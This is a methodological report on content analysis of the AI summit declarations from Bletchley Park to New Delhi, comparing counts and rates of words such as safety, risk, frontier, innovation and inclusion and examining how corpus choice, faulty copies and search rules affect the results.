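# Measuring how the agenda of the AI summits changed by analysing their declarations

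## The four summits and the texts they produced

The AI summits are international meetings where governments, companies and researchers discuss the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom convened the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed, and the participating governments endorsed a declaration at each one. A fifth will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

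Summit declarations are outcome documents, meaning texts that governments or companies adopt or announce at a summit, including statements, annexes and sets of pledges. They are public, short and written in similar diplomatic English, so they seem useful for studying how the agenda has changed. Researchers at several policy institutes have compared them and concluded that governments moved away from safety and towards innovation and development.

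| Summit | Date | Host | Main text | Endorsers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 |
| AI Seoul Summit | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea and the United Kingdom | Seoul Declaration (leaders) and Seoul Ministerial Statement | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU |
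| AI Action Summit, Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | 16–20 February 2026 | India | AI Impact Summit Declaration, also known as the New Delhi Declaration | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency |

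### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The British government gave the first summit a narrow purpose, which its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes as identifying next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The governments at Bletchley warned in their declaration that such models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and expressed special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed on an agenda of building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and building policies in each country to deal with them.

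The UK government's official copy, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), ends with a list of 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024, almost a year after the summit. In the announcement, published by Scoop as *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety*, the minister Judith Collins began with what AI could do for productivity, innovation and economic development before turning to safety.

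South Korea and the United Kingdom organised the second summit together, six months after the first. President Yoon Suk-yeol and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak chaired a leaders' meeting by video link on 21 May 2024 (Yang, *Seoul session stresses AI safety in declaration*, 2024), and ministers met the next day. The two sessions produced three government texts, which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources published together in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted a declaration and an annex on cooperation in the science of AI safety. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU adopted a longer statement.

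The *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) is the first of these texts. In it, the leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as interrelated goals, and the ministers gave each goal its own chapter in their statement. "The Seoul text" can mean any of three documents with different authors and contents. India, for example, endorsed the ministers' statement but not the leaders' declaration.

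A briefing note for EU member states, the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), described the Paris summit planned by France as broader in scope than the first two and listed five topics: AI for public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. In their statement, the participants affirmed six priorities, including narrower digital divides, thriving innovation and AI that is "sustainable for people and the planet". They also discussed AI and energy, for the first time at one of these summits. Safety appears in the list of priorities as one of seven adjectives, and again in a later paragraph that commends the work done at Bletchley and Seoul. A footnote in the version that EU delegations received a few days before the summit, the Council of the European Union's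 *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), limits the statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits", so the comparison excludes military AI.

Sources differ on how many governments endorsed the Paris statement. The list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has 58 countries, as well as the EU and the African Union Commission. The events organisation Climate Action counted 61 countries, plus the same two organisations. Later additions could explain the difference, though neither source confirms this. The United Kingdom and the United States are on neither list.

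The New Delhi summit ran from 16 to 20 February 2026, and its exhibition stayed open one more day (ThePrint, 2026). The declaration gives 19 February as the date participants gathered. The declaration has seven thematic parts, which the Indian hosts called chakras: access to AI resources, economic growth and social good, secure and trusted AI, science, social empowerment, human capital, and energy-efficient and resilient systems. Each part pairs a general aim with at least one voluntary product, such as a charter, a shared library of tools or a set of guiding principles.

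The number of endorsers of the New Delhi Declaration rose in the days after the summit. *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), from India's state broadcaster News On AIR, reported 88 on 21 February. These were 86 countries and two international organisations, according to the Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had brought the total to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The later list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency. The figures 88, 91 and 92 were therefore each correct on some date, but ThePrint was wrong to describe all 88 endorsers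 as countries.

### Legal status and authorship

No government took on a legal obligation by endorsing any of these texts. The clearest evidence is that the European Union, whose member states must approve such texts before it can endorse them, classes all four as non-binding instruments under its procedures. The relevant papers are the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2023) for Bletchley, its *Information to the Council and request for endorsement* (2024) for Seoul, the previously mentioned briefing note for Paris, and *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026), a Council document in the Austrian Parliament's records, for New Delhi.

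The New Delhi declaration uses "non-binding" three times and "voluntary" ten times, not counting the list of endorsers. "Non-binding" does not occur in the Bletchley Declaration, the three Seoul documents or the Paris statement. None of these texts is legally binding, so the change in wording between 2023 and 2026 reflects how much the drafters wanted to stress that status, not a change in the status itself.

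Those drafters usually work for the host. By diplomatic custom, the host government prepares a text, sends it to the other delegations, collects their objections and revises it. The EU papers do not name the drafters, but they show how early the drafting takes place. The European Commission showed drafts of the Paris statement to member states' delegations on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025 and submitted the final version on 4 February, six days before the summit opened. EU governments had approved the Bletchley text two days before that summit began. For New Delhi, delegations received a revised draft, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), on 10 February, nine days before the leaders gathered. The leaders' conversations at the summits can therefore have had little effect on the wording.

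The hosts' themes are easy to recognise in the texts. Britain called the Bletchley meeting to discuss frontier AI, and the declaration focuses on it. The title of the Paris statement echoes the Paris Pact for People and the Planet, an earlier French initiative on development finance that the statement's first paragraph cites. The New Delhi declaration opens with an Indian maxim about the welfare and happiness of all. Because there are only four texts and the main host changed at every summit, it is hard to separate a change in what governments in general wanted from a change in who wrote the first draft.

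### The claim and how to test it

*For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), from Carnegie India, the New Delhi centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives the most detailed version of the claim that the summits moved from the existential risks of frontier AI to diffusion, adoption and development. In one of the essays, Bharadwaj supports this with a table of references to "AI safety" in the declarations: 15 for Bletchley, 14 for Seoul, 6 for Paris and none for New Delhi. Bharadwaj interprets the term's absence from the New Delhi declaration as a turn towards "secure and trusted AI".

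The table has no counting rule, so it is unclear whether titles are included, whether "safety" on its own qualifies, and which of the Seoul documents the count of 14 comes from. The adjacent column of endorsers also contains small errors. It gives Seoul nine countries and the EU but names ten countries, and it gives New Delhi 92 countries plus the EU and IFAD, while the foreign ministry's list has 90. These problems don't refute the claim, but they justify a recount. Carnegie India was also a partner to one of the summit's working groups, so its researchers were not entirely outside observers of the change they describe.

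Anda Bologa makes a blunter argument in a piece for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in Washington. Bologa contrasts the Bletchley text, which repeats "risk" and "safety", with the New Delhi declaration, which uses neither word, and concludes that the core promise is now growth and diffusion instead of restraint. The argument also draws on speeches, the investment plans that governments announced in Paris, and American hostility to regulation.

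Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), written by researchers who attended the New Delhi summit, describes the same shift from safety as the organising frame to diffusion, adoption and development, but is more cautious about its significance. Safety was still a subject of panels and side events in New Delhi, and the paper interprets the passage on "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" as a sign that it kept a place in the declaration too. Singh and colleagues similarly report that a working group titled "Safe and Trusted AI" proposed a shared repository for safety testing, even though the declaration does not use the word "safety".

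These accounts combine several claims: that governments wrote less about safety, more about innovation, and more about inclusion, which here means access to AI for poorer countries and for groups that the technology has so far served badly. Any of these could be true without the others. Inclusion and innovation were also hardly new in 2026. The opening paragraph of the Bletchley Declaration already welcomes efforts to promote "inclusive economic growth, sustainable development and innovation", so the claim can hold only if it is about proportions. Inferring a change in agenda from a change in wording is a further step, which word counts alone cannot justify.

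Content analysis is the standard way to test the propositions about wording. It turns text into data using fixed rules that another person could repeat. The simplest form starts from a list of words that stand for a theme, such as "safety", "safe" and "risk" for safety. The analyst chooses these words before reading the declarations, because someone who has already read them can easily pick words that give the expected answer.

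Many entries on such a list are stems, the shared beginnings of related words. The stem "inclusi" covers inclusive, inclusion and inclusivity, so the result is the same whether a drafter uses the noun or the adjective. Stems can also match too many words. "Safe" matches "safeguards", which the leaders at Seoul used for protections around AI systems and the ministers used once for protecting intellectual property. Whoever writes the counting rules has to decide whether to include such cases.

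The last step corrects for length by converting the number of occurrences to a rate per 1,000 words. Ten mentions of safety give a rate of 20 in a text of 500 words, but a rate of 5 in a text of 2,000 words. Raw totals like those in Bharadwaj's table would be the same for both texts.

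## Choosing which texts to compare

Before counting words in the summit texts, an analyst must choose the corpus, the set of texts to include. This is fairly easy for Paris and New Delhi, because governments endorsed one general text at each. At Seoul they adopted several, and the choice between them can determine whether the use of a word appears to rise or fall.

### Leaders or ministers

"Risk" and its forms (such as "risks" and "risk-based") occur 18 times in the Bletchley Declaration, 4 times in the leaders' declaration from Seoul, and 22 times in the statement that ministers adopted a day later. "Frontier" occurs 8, 2 and 13 times in the same texts. Two analysts, both counting correctly, can therefore reach opposite conclusions. One who compares Bletchley with the leaders' declaration will report that mentions of risk fell by more than three-quarters in six months, while one who uses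 the ministers' statement will report an increase.

The table below gives hand counts from the body of each text, excluding titles and section headings. "Safeguards" and "safely" do not count as safety words.

| Text | Adopted by | "Safe" or "safety" | "Risk" and its forms | "Frontier" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | 15 | 18 | 8 |
| Seoul Declaration | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU | 12 | 4 | 2 |
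| Seoul Statement of Intent (annex to the declaration) | The same leaders | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | Ministers of 27 countries and the EU | 25 | 22 | 13 |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies at first | 7 | 21 | 12 |

Length explains part of the gap, since the leaders' declaration has about 680 words and the ministers' statement about 1,700. Per 1,000 words, "risk" occurs roughly 6 times in the leaders' text, 13 times in the ministers' and 16 times in the Bletchley Declaration. The rate therefore falls between Bletchley and Seoul whichever Seoul text is used, steeply with the leaders' and modestly with the ministers'. For "frontier", the two texts still give opposite results after adjusting for length: the rate more than halves with the leaders' text and rises slightly with the ministers'.

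The two texts also had different purposes. The leaders set general goals, while the ministers wanted to "focus on actionable items" that would put those goals into practice, which meant specifying the risks and who should deal with them. The safety chapter in the ministers' text contains 14 of the 22 mentions of risk, and the innovation chapter contains none. Drafting style also adds to the total, since nine of the 13 uses of "frontier" are in the phrase "frontier AI models or systems", which the drafters repeated in full instead of shortening it to "these models".

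There is a reasonable case for using the leaders' declaration. People usually mean this text when they say "the Seoul Declaration", leaders outrank ministers, and a short statement of general aims is closer to what governments endorsed in Paris and New Delhi.

Rank is a weaker argument for the comparison with Bletchley, however. According to the UK government's summary of that summit, the countries attending agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023, and the leaders' session with AI developers took place the next day. That session had its own outcome document, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), about testing new models before and after their release. It names the same ten countries and the EU that adopted the Seoul Declaration six months later. In terms of who took part, this little-cited statement is a closer counterpart to the Seoul leaders' text than the better-known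 Bletchley Declaration is.

The ministers' statement is much closer to the Bletchley Declaration in which countries endorsed it. Of the 28 countries in the original Bletchley list, 25 endorsed the ministers' text and only 10 the leaders'. Brazil, China and Ireland are missing from the ministers' list, and Mexico and New Zealand are new. MLex (2024), a news service on regulation, reported that China was present at the ministers' meetings but was not part of the agreements. Comparing the Bletchley Declaration with the ministers' statement therefore holds membership nearly constant, so a change in wording is less likely to reflect a change in which countries endorsed the text.

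Leaving out the ministers' statement would also remove what one of the hosts advertised as a main result. *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a UK government press release from the end of the summit, highlighted that countries had agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI. The leaders' declaration doesn't mention thresholds. An analyst who reads only that text could conclude that governments had already lost interest in severe risks by May 2024, even though 27 of them had just signed a detailed account of those risks.

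On balance, the ministers' statement is the better match for Bletchley, while the leaders' declaration is arguably closer to Paris in style and level of detail. This makes it harder to trace a single trend across the four summits.

### Two published counts of safety words

Two published tables show how much the choice of texts affects the counts. Bharadwaj's table, in the collection by Singh and colleagues, lists 15, 14, 6 and 0 references for the four summits in order. The table in *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, a page on a website about the Indian policy expert Sunil Abraham, lists 82, 38, 6 and 0. The tables agree on the last two summits, but the second table's count for the first summit is more than five times as high.

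Bharadwaj's numbers come from the declarations alone. The source note under the table cites the leaders' declaration for Seoul, so the count was meant to cover that text, but we can't tell from it how Bharadwaj counted. "Safe" and "safety" occur 15 times in the body of the Bletchley Declaration, as in the table, but 12 times in the body of the Seoul Declaration. Seoul reaches the table's 14 if the title and one use of "safeguards" are added, but adding titles also takes Bletchley to 16. The exact phrase in the column heading, "AI Safety", occurs 4 times in the Bletchley Declaration and 7 times in the Seoul Declaration, so counting only that phrase would reverse the direction of change between the first two summits.

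The small difference between 14 and 12 doesn't undermine Bharadwaj's main finding, which rests on the drop to 6 and then to zero. The table on Abraham's site has a larger problem. The page describes its corpus only as "major outcome documents", but readers can work out from the numbers which texts it includes.

The table's Bletchley column almost certainly combines the declaration with two statements that Britain issued as chair. The column lists 57 mentions of risk, which is the sum of 18 in the declaration, 34 in the chair's summary (including its section headings) and 5 in the statement on safety testing. The totals for "inclusive" (14) and "harm" (9) across these three texts also match the table.

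The texts behind the Seoul column are harder to identify, because two combinations produce its 26 mentions of risk. The first consists of the leaders' declaration (4), its annex (1) and the companies' safety pledges (21). The second consists of the leaders' declaration (4) and the ministers' statement (22). Only the first matches the table's counts for "rights" and "security". "Rights" occurs once in the first combination, as in the table, and five times in the second. The page's own list of Seoul documents also suggests the first combination, since it describes the declaration, the annex and the pledges but not the ministers' statement.

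The safety row is close to these reconstructions but does not match them exactly. "Safe" and "safety" occur 75 times in the three Bletchley texts and 34 times in the three Seoul texts, while the table has 82 and 38. Counting titles and the adverb "safely" would account for the whole difference for Seoul and most of it for Bletchley.

Pooling documents is legitimate if the analyst does it for every summit. The table compares three texts each from Bletchley and Seoul with what appears to be one text each from Paris and New Delhi. The page then reports that safety references dropped by 84.2% between Seoul and Paris, from 38 to 6. With only the Seoul leaders' declaration, the drop is 50% (from 12 to 6), and with only the ministers' statement it is 76% (from 25 to 6). References fall in every case, but the size of the drop depends on which Seoul texts are counted.

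The extra Bletchley texts also have a different status from the declaration. The UK government issued the chair's summary in its own name and included points that it called UK priorities, beyond its role as chair. The summary contributes half of the safety words in the pooled Bletchley texts. Using it as evidence of what 28 governments wanted counts the UK's views a second time, through the document over which the UK had the most control.

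Some cells in the table are hard to defend whichever texts are compared. The row for "open" has a zero for New Delhi, although the declaration contains the word "Open-source", possibly because a case-sensitive search missed the capital letter. The zero also conflicts with the text further down the page, which credits the New Delhi declaration with an "explicit embrace of open AI resources". The same row has 7 for Seoul, but the declaration, annex and company pledges contain only "openness" and the company name OpenAI, once each. The New Delhi column has zeros in ten of its twelve rows, including those for inclusion and sustainability, so it needs a complete recount before anyone relies on it. The page dates from 13 February 2026, before the summit began, so someone must have added that column after the original analysis.

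The openness row needs particularly careful checking because openness is the topic in which the site has the most obvious stake. Another of its pages, *Sunil Abraham at India AI Impact Summit 2026*, identifies Abraham as a Public Policy Director at Meta, a company that has released many of its models for others to download and modify. This connection is not evidence of manipulation, and the errors don't all favour one conclusion. A zero for openness in New Delhi weakens the page's argument that the summits were moving towards it.

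### Annexes and company pledges

The *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024) is the hardest document to classify. It belongs in the corpus on formal grounds, because the leaders annexed it to their declaration and the UK government publishes the two together as texts agreed by the same leaders. But it covers only cooperation between the public bodies that test AI models and study their risks, and it uses "safe" or "safety" 15 times in a text shorter than the declaration.

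Adding the annex raises the Seoul leaders' total from 12 to 27, well above Bletchley's 15. Mentions of risk go only from 4 to 5, and mentions of "frontier" stay at 2. The leaders' output at Seoul would then look more concerned with safety than the Bletchley Declaration by one measure and far less concerned by the other two. The total rises so much because "AI safety" had become the name of a field of research and of a type of institute, and the annex is about both, so the word appears in it often.

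For consistency, anyone who includes Seoul's annex should also consider the specialised documents attached to later summits. In New Delhi these included the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a voluntary framework for access to AI resources. Singh and colleagues report that 25 countries and international organisations endorsed it, far fewer than endorsed the declaration. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report* (2026) lists that summit's voluntary initiatives, company commitments and declaration separately, which is sensible because different groups backed each of them.

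Whether to include company pledges depends on whose priorities the analysis is about. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, companies promised to assess the risks of their most capable models, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, contains 21 mentions of risk, more than five times as many as the leaders' declaration (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). These pledges account for most of the risk language in the Seoul column of the table on Abraham's site.

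The argument for including the companies' pledges is that governments helped bring them about. The British and South Korean governments announced the pledges, and the leaders noted them in their declaration. An account of the Seoul summit that omits them leaves out one of the summit's most specific results. But companies made the pledges, and no government undertook to hold back a model. A government can welcome such a pledge without being willing to require it by law.

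In New Delhi, companies signed a different kind of text, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. According to Singh and colleagues, thirteen developers agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated information about how people use their systems, and to improve testing in underrepresented languages and cultural contexts. Neither commitment deals with severe risks. *The Big Picture*, an analysis by the consulting firm The Asia Group, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. All seven had also made the Seoul pledges.

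A corpus with both sets of company pledges would therefore show a sharper move away from risk than the government texts do. Part of that contrast would be misleading, because the New Delhi commitments did not cancel the Seoul ones, and a company that has already promised to publish a safety framework has little reason to promise it again. The Indian hosts probably just asked the companies for something new. The pledges are useful evidence of what each host wanted from industry, but poor evidence of the priorities of the dozens of other governments at each summit.

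Lists of corporate signatories also change over time. The Seoul list began with 16 companies, and the UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records that further organisations had joined by 7 February 2025. These additions probably explain why the page on Abraham's site refers to 20 companies while Singh and colleagues refer to 16.

### Why the copy matters

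Even after choosing a text, an analyst can get a wrong count from a faulty copy. In the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' copy of the leaders' declaration, 22 of the 35 instances of "AI" have a lower-case L in place of the capital I. The two look identical in many typefaces, but a computer treats them as different letters.

A search of that declaration for "AI safety" finds one match, in the name of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, but the phrase occurs seven times. The annex and the ministers' statement on the same page do not have this fault, so the error distorts comparisons with the declaration. The search finds one use by the leaders and nine by the ministers, when the leaders used the phrase seven times. A reader who already expected the leaders to be less interested in safety would have no reason to doubt the result.

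Checking against a second copy may not reveal the problem. The version from Japan's foreign ministry has the same substitutions, and the one on the policy website Digital Watch has them at least in its opening paragraphs. All three copies also say "on November 2023", where the UK government's copy has "in November 2023". The shared mistakes suggest that all three come from one faulty file, perhaps a scan that software converted into text. If so, their agreement is no evidence that the wording is correct. The Japanese file also prints the declaration and the annex together, so a search for "safety" in the whole file returns matches from both.

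The British copy is clean in this respect, but its spelling is inconsistent. In the leaders' declaration, "recognize" and "recognizing" appear three times with a z and "recognise" once with an s, so a search for the British spelling alone would find only one of the four cases. This hardly affects a count of safety words, but it greatly affects a study of the verbs governments use to commit themselves.

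These errors are easy to avoid. Searching for "safety" instead of "AI safety" avoids the faulty letter, as does correcting every mistaken "Al" before counting. Reading each match in its sentence also helps. One of the 25 safety words in the ministers' statement is in the phrase "social safety nets", which is unrelated to AI safety.

### A rule for selecting texts

A defensible corpus consists of all the general texts that governments jointly adopted or endorsed at a summit. There are five: the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul leaders' declaration, the Seoul ministers' statement, the Paris statement and the New Delhi declaration. This rule excludes chair's statements, company pledges and documents on a single subject, including the Seoul annex. The analyst should take each text from an official copy, check it for errors, remove titles, headings and lists of endorsers, and record the date of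 the copy.

The two Seoul texts should stay in separate columns. Adding them would count ten countries and the EU twice, since they endorsed both, and an average would describe a document that nobody adopted. The analyst can report a change between 2023 and 2024 if a measure rises in both texts relative to Bletchley or falls in both, but if it rises in one and falls in the other, as the rate of "frontier" does, the result depends on which text is used.

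The most debatable exclusion under this rule is the annex, because leaders did agree to it, so a careful analysis should also report the Seoul total with the annex included. The rule also excludes the company pledges, which include the most concrete promises about dangerous models made at Seoul. Leaving them out makes the change between Seoul and New Delhi look smaller, because the 2024 pledges are mostly about severe risks and the 2026 pledges are about usage data and languages.

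## Counting the words of risk, safety, frontier, innovation and inclusion

If the published accounts of the summits are right, words for safety, risk and frontier AI should appear less often from one declaration to the next, and words for innovation and inclusion more often. The count below uses one text from each summit, which for Seoul is the leaders' declaration. The Seoul ministers' statement serves as a check on any change between 2023 and 2024.

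Researchers call the word-list method dictionary analysis. *A New Semisupervised Technique for Polarity Analysis using Masked Language Models* (Watanabe, 2026) explains that the method gives each listed word a score of one and every other word a score of zero. A passing mention of safety therefore counts as much as a mention in the main sentence of a paragraph.

The list used here has five entries:

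- Safety: "safe" and "safety", but not "safeguard" and its forms.
- Risk: "risk", "risks" and compounds such as "risk-based".
- Frontier: "frontier".
- Innovation: any word containing "innovat", which covers innovation, innovative and pro-innovation.
- Inclusion: any word beginning with "inclusi".

When measuring length, a hyphenated word counts as one word and dashes don't count. The four words in Devanagari script at the start of the New Delhi declaration count like any others. As in the earlier counts, titles, headings and separate lists of endorsers don't count, and neither do paragraph numbers.

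The rate is then:

rate = (occurrences ÷ words in the text) × 1,000

The table gives hand counts from the official texts, with the rate per 1,000 words in brackets. For example, the Bletchley Declaration has 15 safety words out of 1,135, or 13.2 per 1,000.

| | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul leaders 2024 | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 1,135 | 682 | 796 | 891 |
| Safe, safety | 15 (13.2) | 12 (17.6) | 6 (7.5) | 0 |
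| Risk | 18 (15.9) | 4 (5.9) | 1 (1.3) | 0 |
| Frontier | 8 (7.0) | 2 (2.9) | 0 | 0 |
| Innovation, innovative | 2 (1.8) | 5 (7.3) | 3 (3.8) | 4 (4.5) |
| Inclusive, inclusivity | 6 (5.3) | 5 (7.3) | 4 (5.0) | 0 |

The numbers in this table can be compared along a row but not down a column, because the word list may cover a larger share of the vocabulary for one theme than for another. Safety words are two and a half times as frequent as inclusion words in the Bletchley Declaration, for example, but this doesn't mean that governments cared two and a half times as much about safety. Watanabe warns that a list that is too short underestimates how much a text is about a theme, which makes results from different lists nearly impossible to compare.

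Researchers normally use much longer word lists. Watanabe's benchmark was a standard dictionary with 294 words for health and 213 for achievement, applied to about 92,000 articles from the newspaper China Daily. When Watanabe replaced the achievement dictionary with random samples of ten of its words, the scores for individual articles had a typical correlation of only 0.44 with the scores from the full list. Five short lists can therefore show how the use of those words changed, but they are a crude measure of the themes behind them.

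### The effect of text length

The number of safety words fell from 15 in the Bletchley Declaration to 12 in the Seoul declaration, but their rate rose by a third, from 13.2 to 17.6 per 1,000 words. The Seoul declaration is only 60% as long, so at the Bletchley rate it would have had 9 safety words. The drop in the raw count therefore mostly reflects the shorter document and is poor evidence that leaders were already losing interest in safety by May 2024.

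The rate is the better measure for a claim about proportions. But dividing by length assumes that a text twice as long has twice as many occasions to use a word, which isn't true of names. Drafters tend to mention the previous summit once or twice, however long the new declaration is, so those mentions raise the rate more in a short text.

Four of the twelve safety words in the Seoul declaration appear in names: the AI Safety Summit, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the annex on AI safety science, and a UN resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, whose title the leaders quoted in full. The Bletchley and Paris texts each have one safety word in a name. The Paris participants also acknowledged the UN's resolutions but didn't quote their titles, so this added no safety words to their total.

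Without names, the counts of safety words are 14, 8, 5 and 0, or 12.3, 11.7, 6.3 and 0 per 1,000 words, and the increase between Bletchley and Seoul disappears. The rate in the ministers' statement from Seoul is about 14 with names and about 12 without them. The frequency of safety language therefore probably changed little between November 2023 and May 2024, then fell by about half in Paris.

One argument for keeping the names in is that leaders chose to emphasise the companies' safety pledges by mentioning them. That justifies counting the reference once, as a sign of approval for the pledges, but not treating the title's length as a measure of concern.

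Counting paragraphs instead of words avoids most of this problem, because a paragraph counts once however often it repeats a word. "Safe" or "safety" occurs in all ten paragraphs of the Bletchley Declaration (treating its two-point agenda as part of the paragraph that introduces it), in eight of the nine at Seoul, in four of the six numbered paragraphs at Paris, and in none of the 19 at New Delhi. The share falls slightly between the first two summits and much more after that. The New Delhi paragraphs are much shorter than the others, so each is less likely to contain any given word, but that can't explain the absence of both words from the whole text.

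Even the length of a text depends on decisions that analysts rarely report. SiliconANGLE's *28 countries sign Bletchley Declaration on AI safety* (2023) gave the declaration's length as about 1,300 words, compared with 1,135 in the table. Including the title, the list of countries and a closing note on terminology raises the table's count to 1,217, which explains about half of the gap. Dividing the same 15 safety words by 1,300 would give a rate of 11.5 per 1,000 words instead of 13.2.

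Similar choices affect the other texts:

- The Seoul leaders named themselves in their opening sentence, using 26 words that the other three declarations put in a separate list or leave out. Without those words, Seoul's safety rate would be 18.3.
- New Delhi is the only one of the four texts with section headings. Including its seven thematic headings raises the length to 914 words and the innovation count from 4 to 5, because one heading is "Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency". The rate goes from 4.5 to 5.5.
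- Seoul's title adds one word each for innovation and inclusion, as well as one for safety. The Council of the European Union's copy of the Paris statement has "Inclusive" in its title, which would bring that text's inclusion count to 5.

None of these adjustments changes a row's overall pattern, but they are as large as some of the differences commentators might interpret. The Seoul declaration is so short that one more counted word changes a rate by 1.5. Differences of that size deserve little weight, even before any statistical test.

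### Search rules and false hits

A count also depends on the exact search term. The phrase "AI safety" occurs 4, 7, 2 and 0 times in the four texts, or at rates of 3.5, 10.3, 2.5 and 0, so by this measure safety language almost tripled between the first two summits. This increase is mostly due to grammar. At Bletchley, governments wrote of "ensuring the safety of AI", of AI "that is safe" and of "safety testing", none of which match the exact phrase. The search misses 11 of the 15 safety words at Bletchley but only 5 of the 12 at Seoul, where three of the seven matches are in names.

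A search for every word that begins with "safe" finds too much, because it includes the ministers' promise to safeguard intellectual property. But the narrower rule in the table misses a relevant passage, since the leaders' single use of "safeguards" is plainly about making AI safe.

The standard measures of this trade-off are precision, the share of matches that are about the theme, and recall, the share of relevant cases that the search finds. Under the narrow rule, the ministers' statement has 25 matches, and at least three are false hits, where the word is used in a different sense from the one the analyst wants. The first is in "social safety nets". The second is in the same sentence, where ministers hoped that AI would help in "ensuring safety from various risks including disasters and accidents", which is about using AI to protect people from other dangers. The third concerns the rights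 and safety of employees in industries that adopt AI, although another reader might count it as relevant.

That leaves 22 genuine matches out of 25, a precision of 88%. The broad rule adds four forms of "safeguard", three of which concern protections around AI models, so 25 of its 29 matches are genuine (86%). If recall covers only words beginning with "safe", the narrow rule finds 22 of the 25 genuine cases (88%) and the broad rule finds them all. Neither rule is clearly better, but it is important to use the same one for every text and to state which one was used.

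These error rates are similar to those in *AI Is Turning Too Human* (2026), a study of how teenagers discuss AI online. Its list of AI-related keywords had a precision of 91.5% and a recall of 85.5% when checked against 297 posts classified by hand. The researchers had first added terms that their earlier list missed, such as the names of chatbots, accepting some loss of precision to find more relevant posts.

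Improving a list in this way makes it harder to test. *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026), which uses keywords to measure uncertainty in newspaper articles, explains that a list revised on one sample must be tested on an independent one, or the results will overstate how well it performs. The teenagers study appears to have tested its final list on posts also used to develop it, so its percentages may somewhat overstate the list's performance.

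The same difficulty affects the summit declarations, and is worse because there are so few of them. The five entries in the table come from a debate among people who had already read the texts, and three of the entries (safety, risk and frontier) were prominent in the first declaration. A list based on the vocabulary of the latest declaration, with words such as "diffusion" and "adoption", would show increases instead. One remedy is to settle the list and its rules now and apply them unchanged to any text from the Geneva summit in June 2027.

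One advantage of a small corpus is that one person can check every match in context. The four declarations together have about 3,500 words, which take under half an hour to read, so there is no need to estimate how many matches are false. For the Polish index, the researchers had to estimate error rates by reading 480 of the articles that their keywords had flagged and 120 near misses, and they concluded that the second group was too small for a precise estimate of recall.

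This kind of check matters most for stems. Shortening "inclusi" to "inclu" would also match "include" and "including", raising the total from 6 to 15 for Bletchley, from 5 to 10 for Seoul and from 4 to 7 for Paris. Most of the additional matches would merely introduce examples. A program that looks only at how words begin will also treat "pro-innovation" in the Bletchley declaration as a word starting with "pro", and so find one innovation word there instead of two.

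False hits matter most when they follow a pattern. *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (Chen, 2026) analysed 85 interviews with four public commentators and found, using keyword counts, that pessimistic language and emphatic certainty rose and fell together. For the investor Ray Dalio, the correlation was 0.85. When a language model classified all 32,625 sentences by meaning, his correlation fell to 0.21. The keyword counts were misleading partly because they ignored sentence structure, so "never absolutely totally confident" counted as a strong expression of certainty.

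The language model could also make mistakes, although Chen got similar results with a second model. A large and consistent result can come from the word list itself, which matters for the summit texts. None of the matches in the table is negated, so negation does not distort these counts. The main dangers are words with more than one meaning and set phrases that drafters repeat without adding anything new.

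### Which trends the counts support

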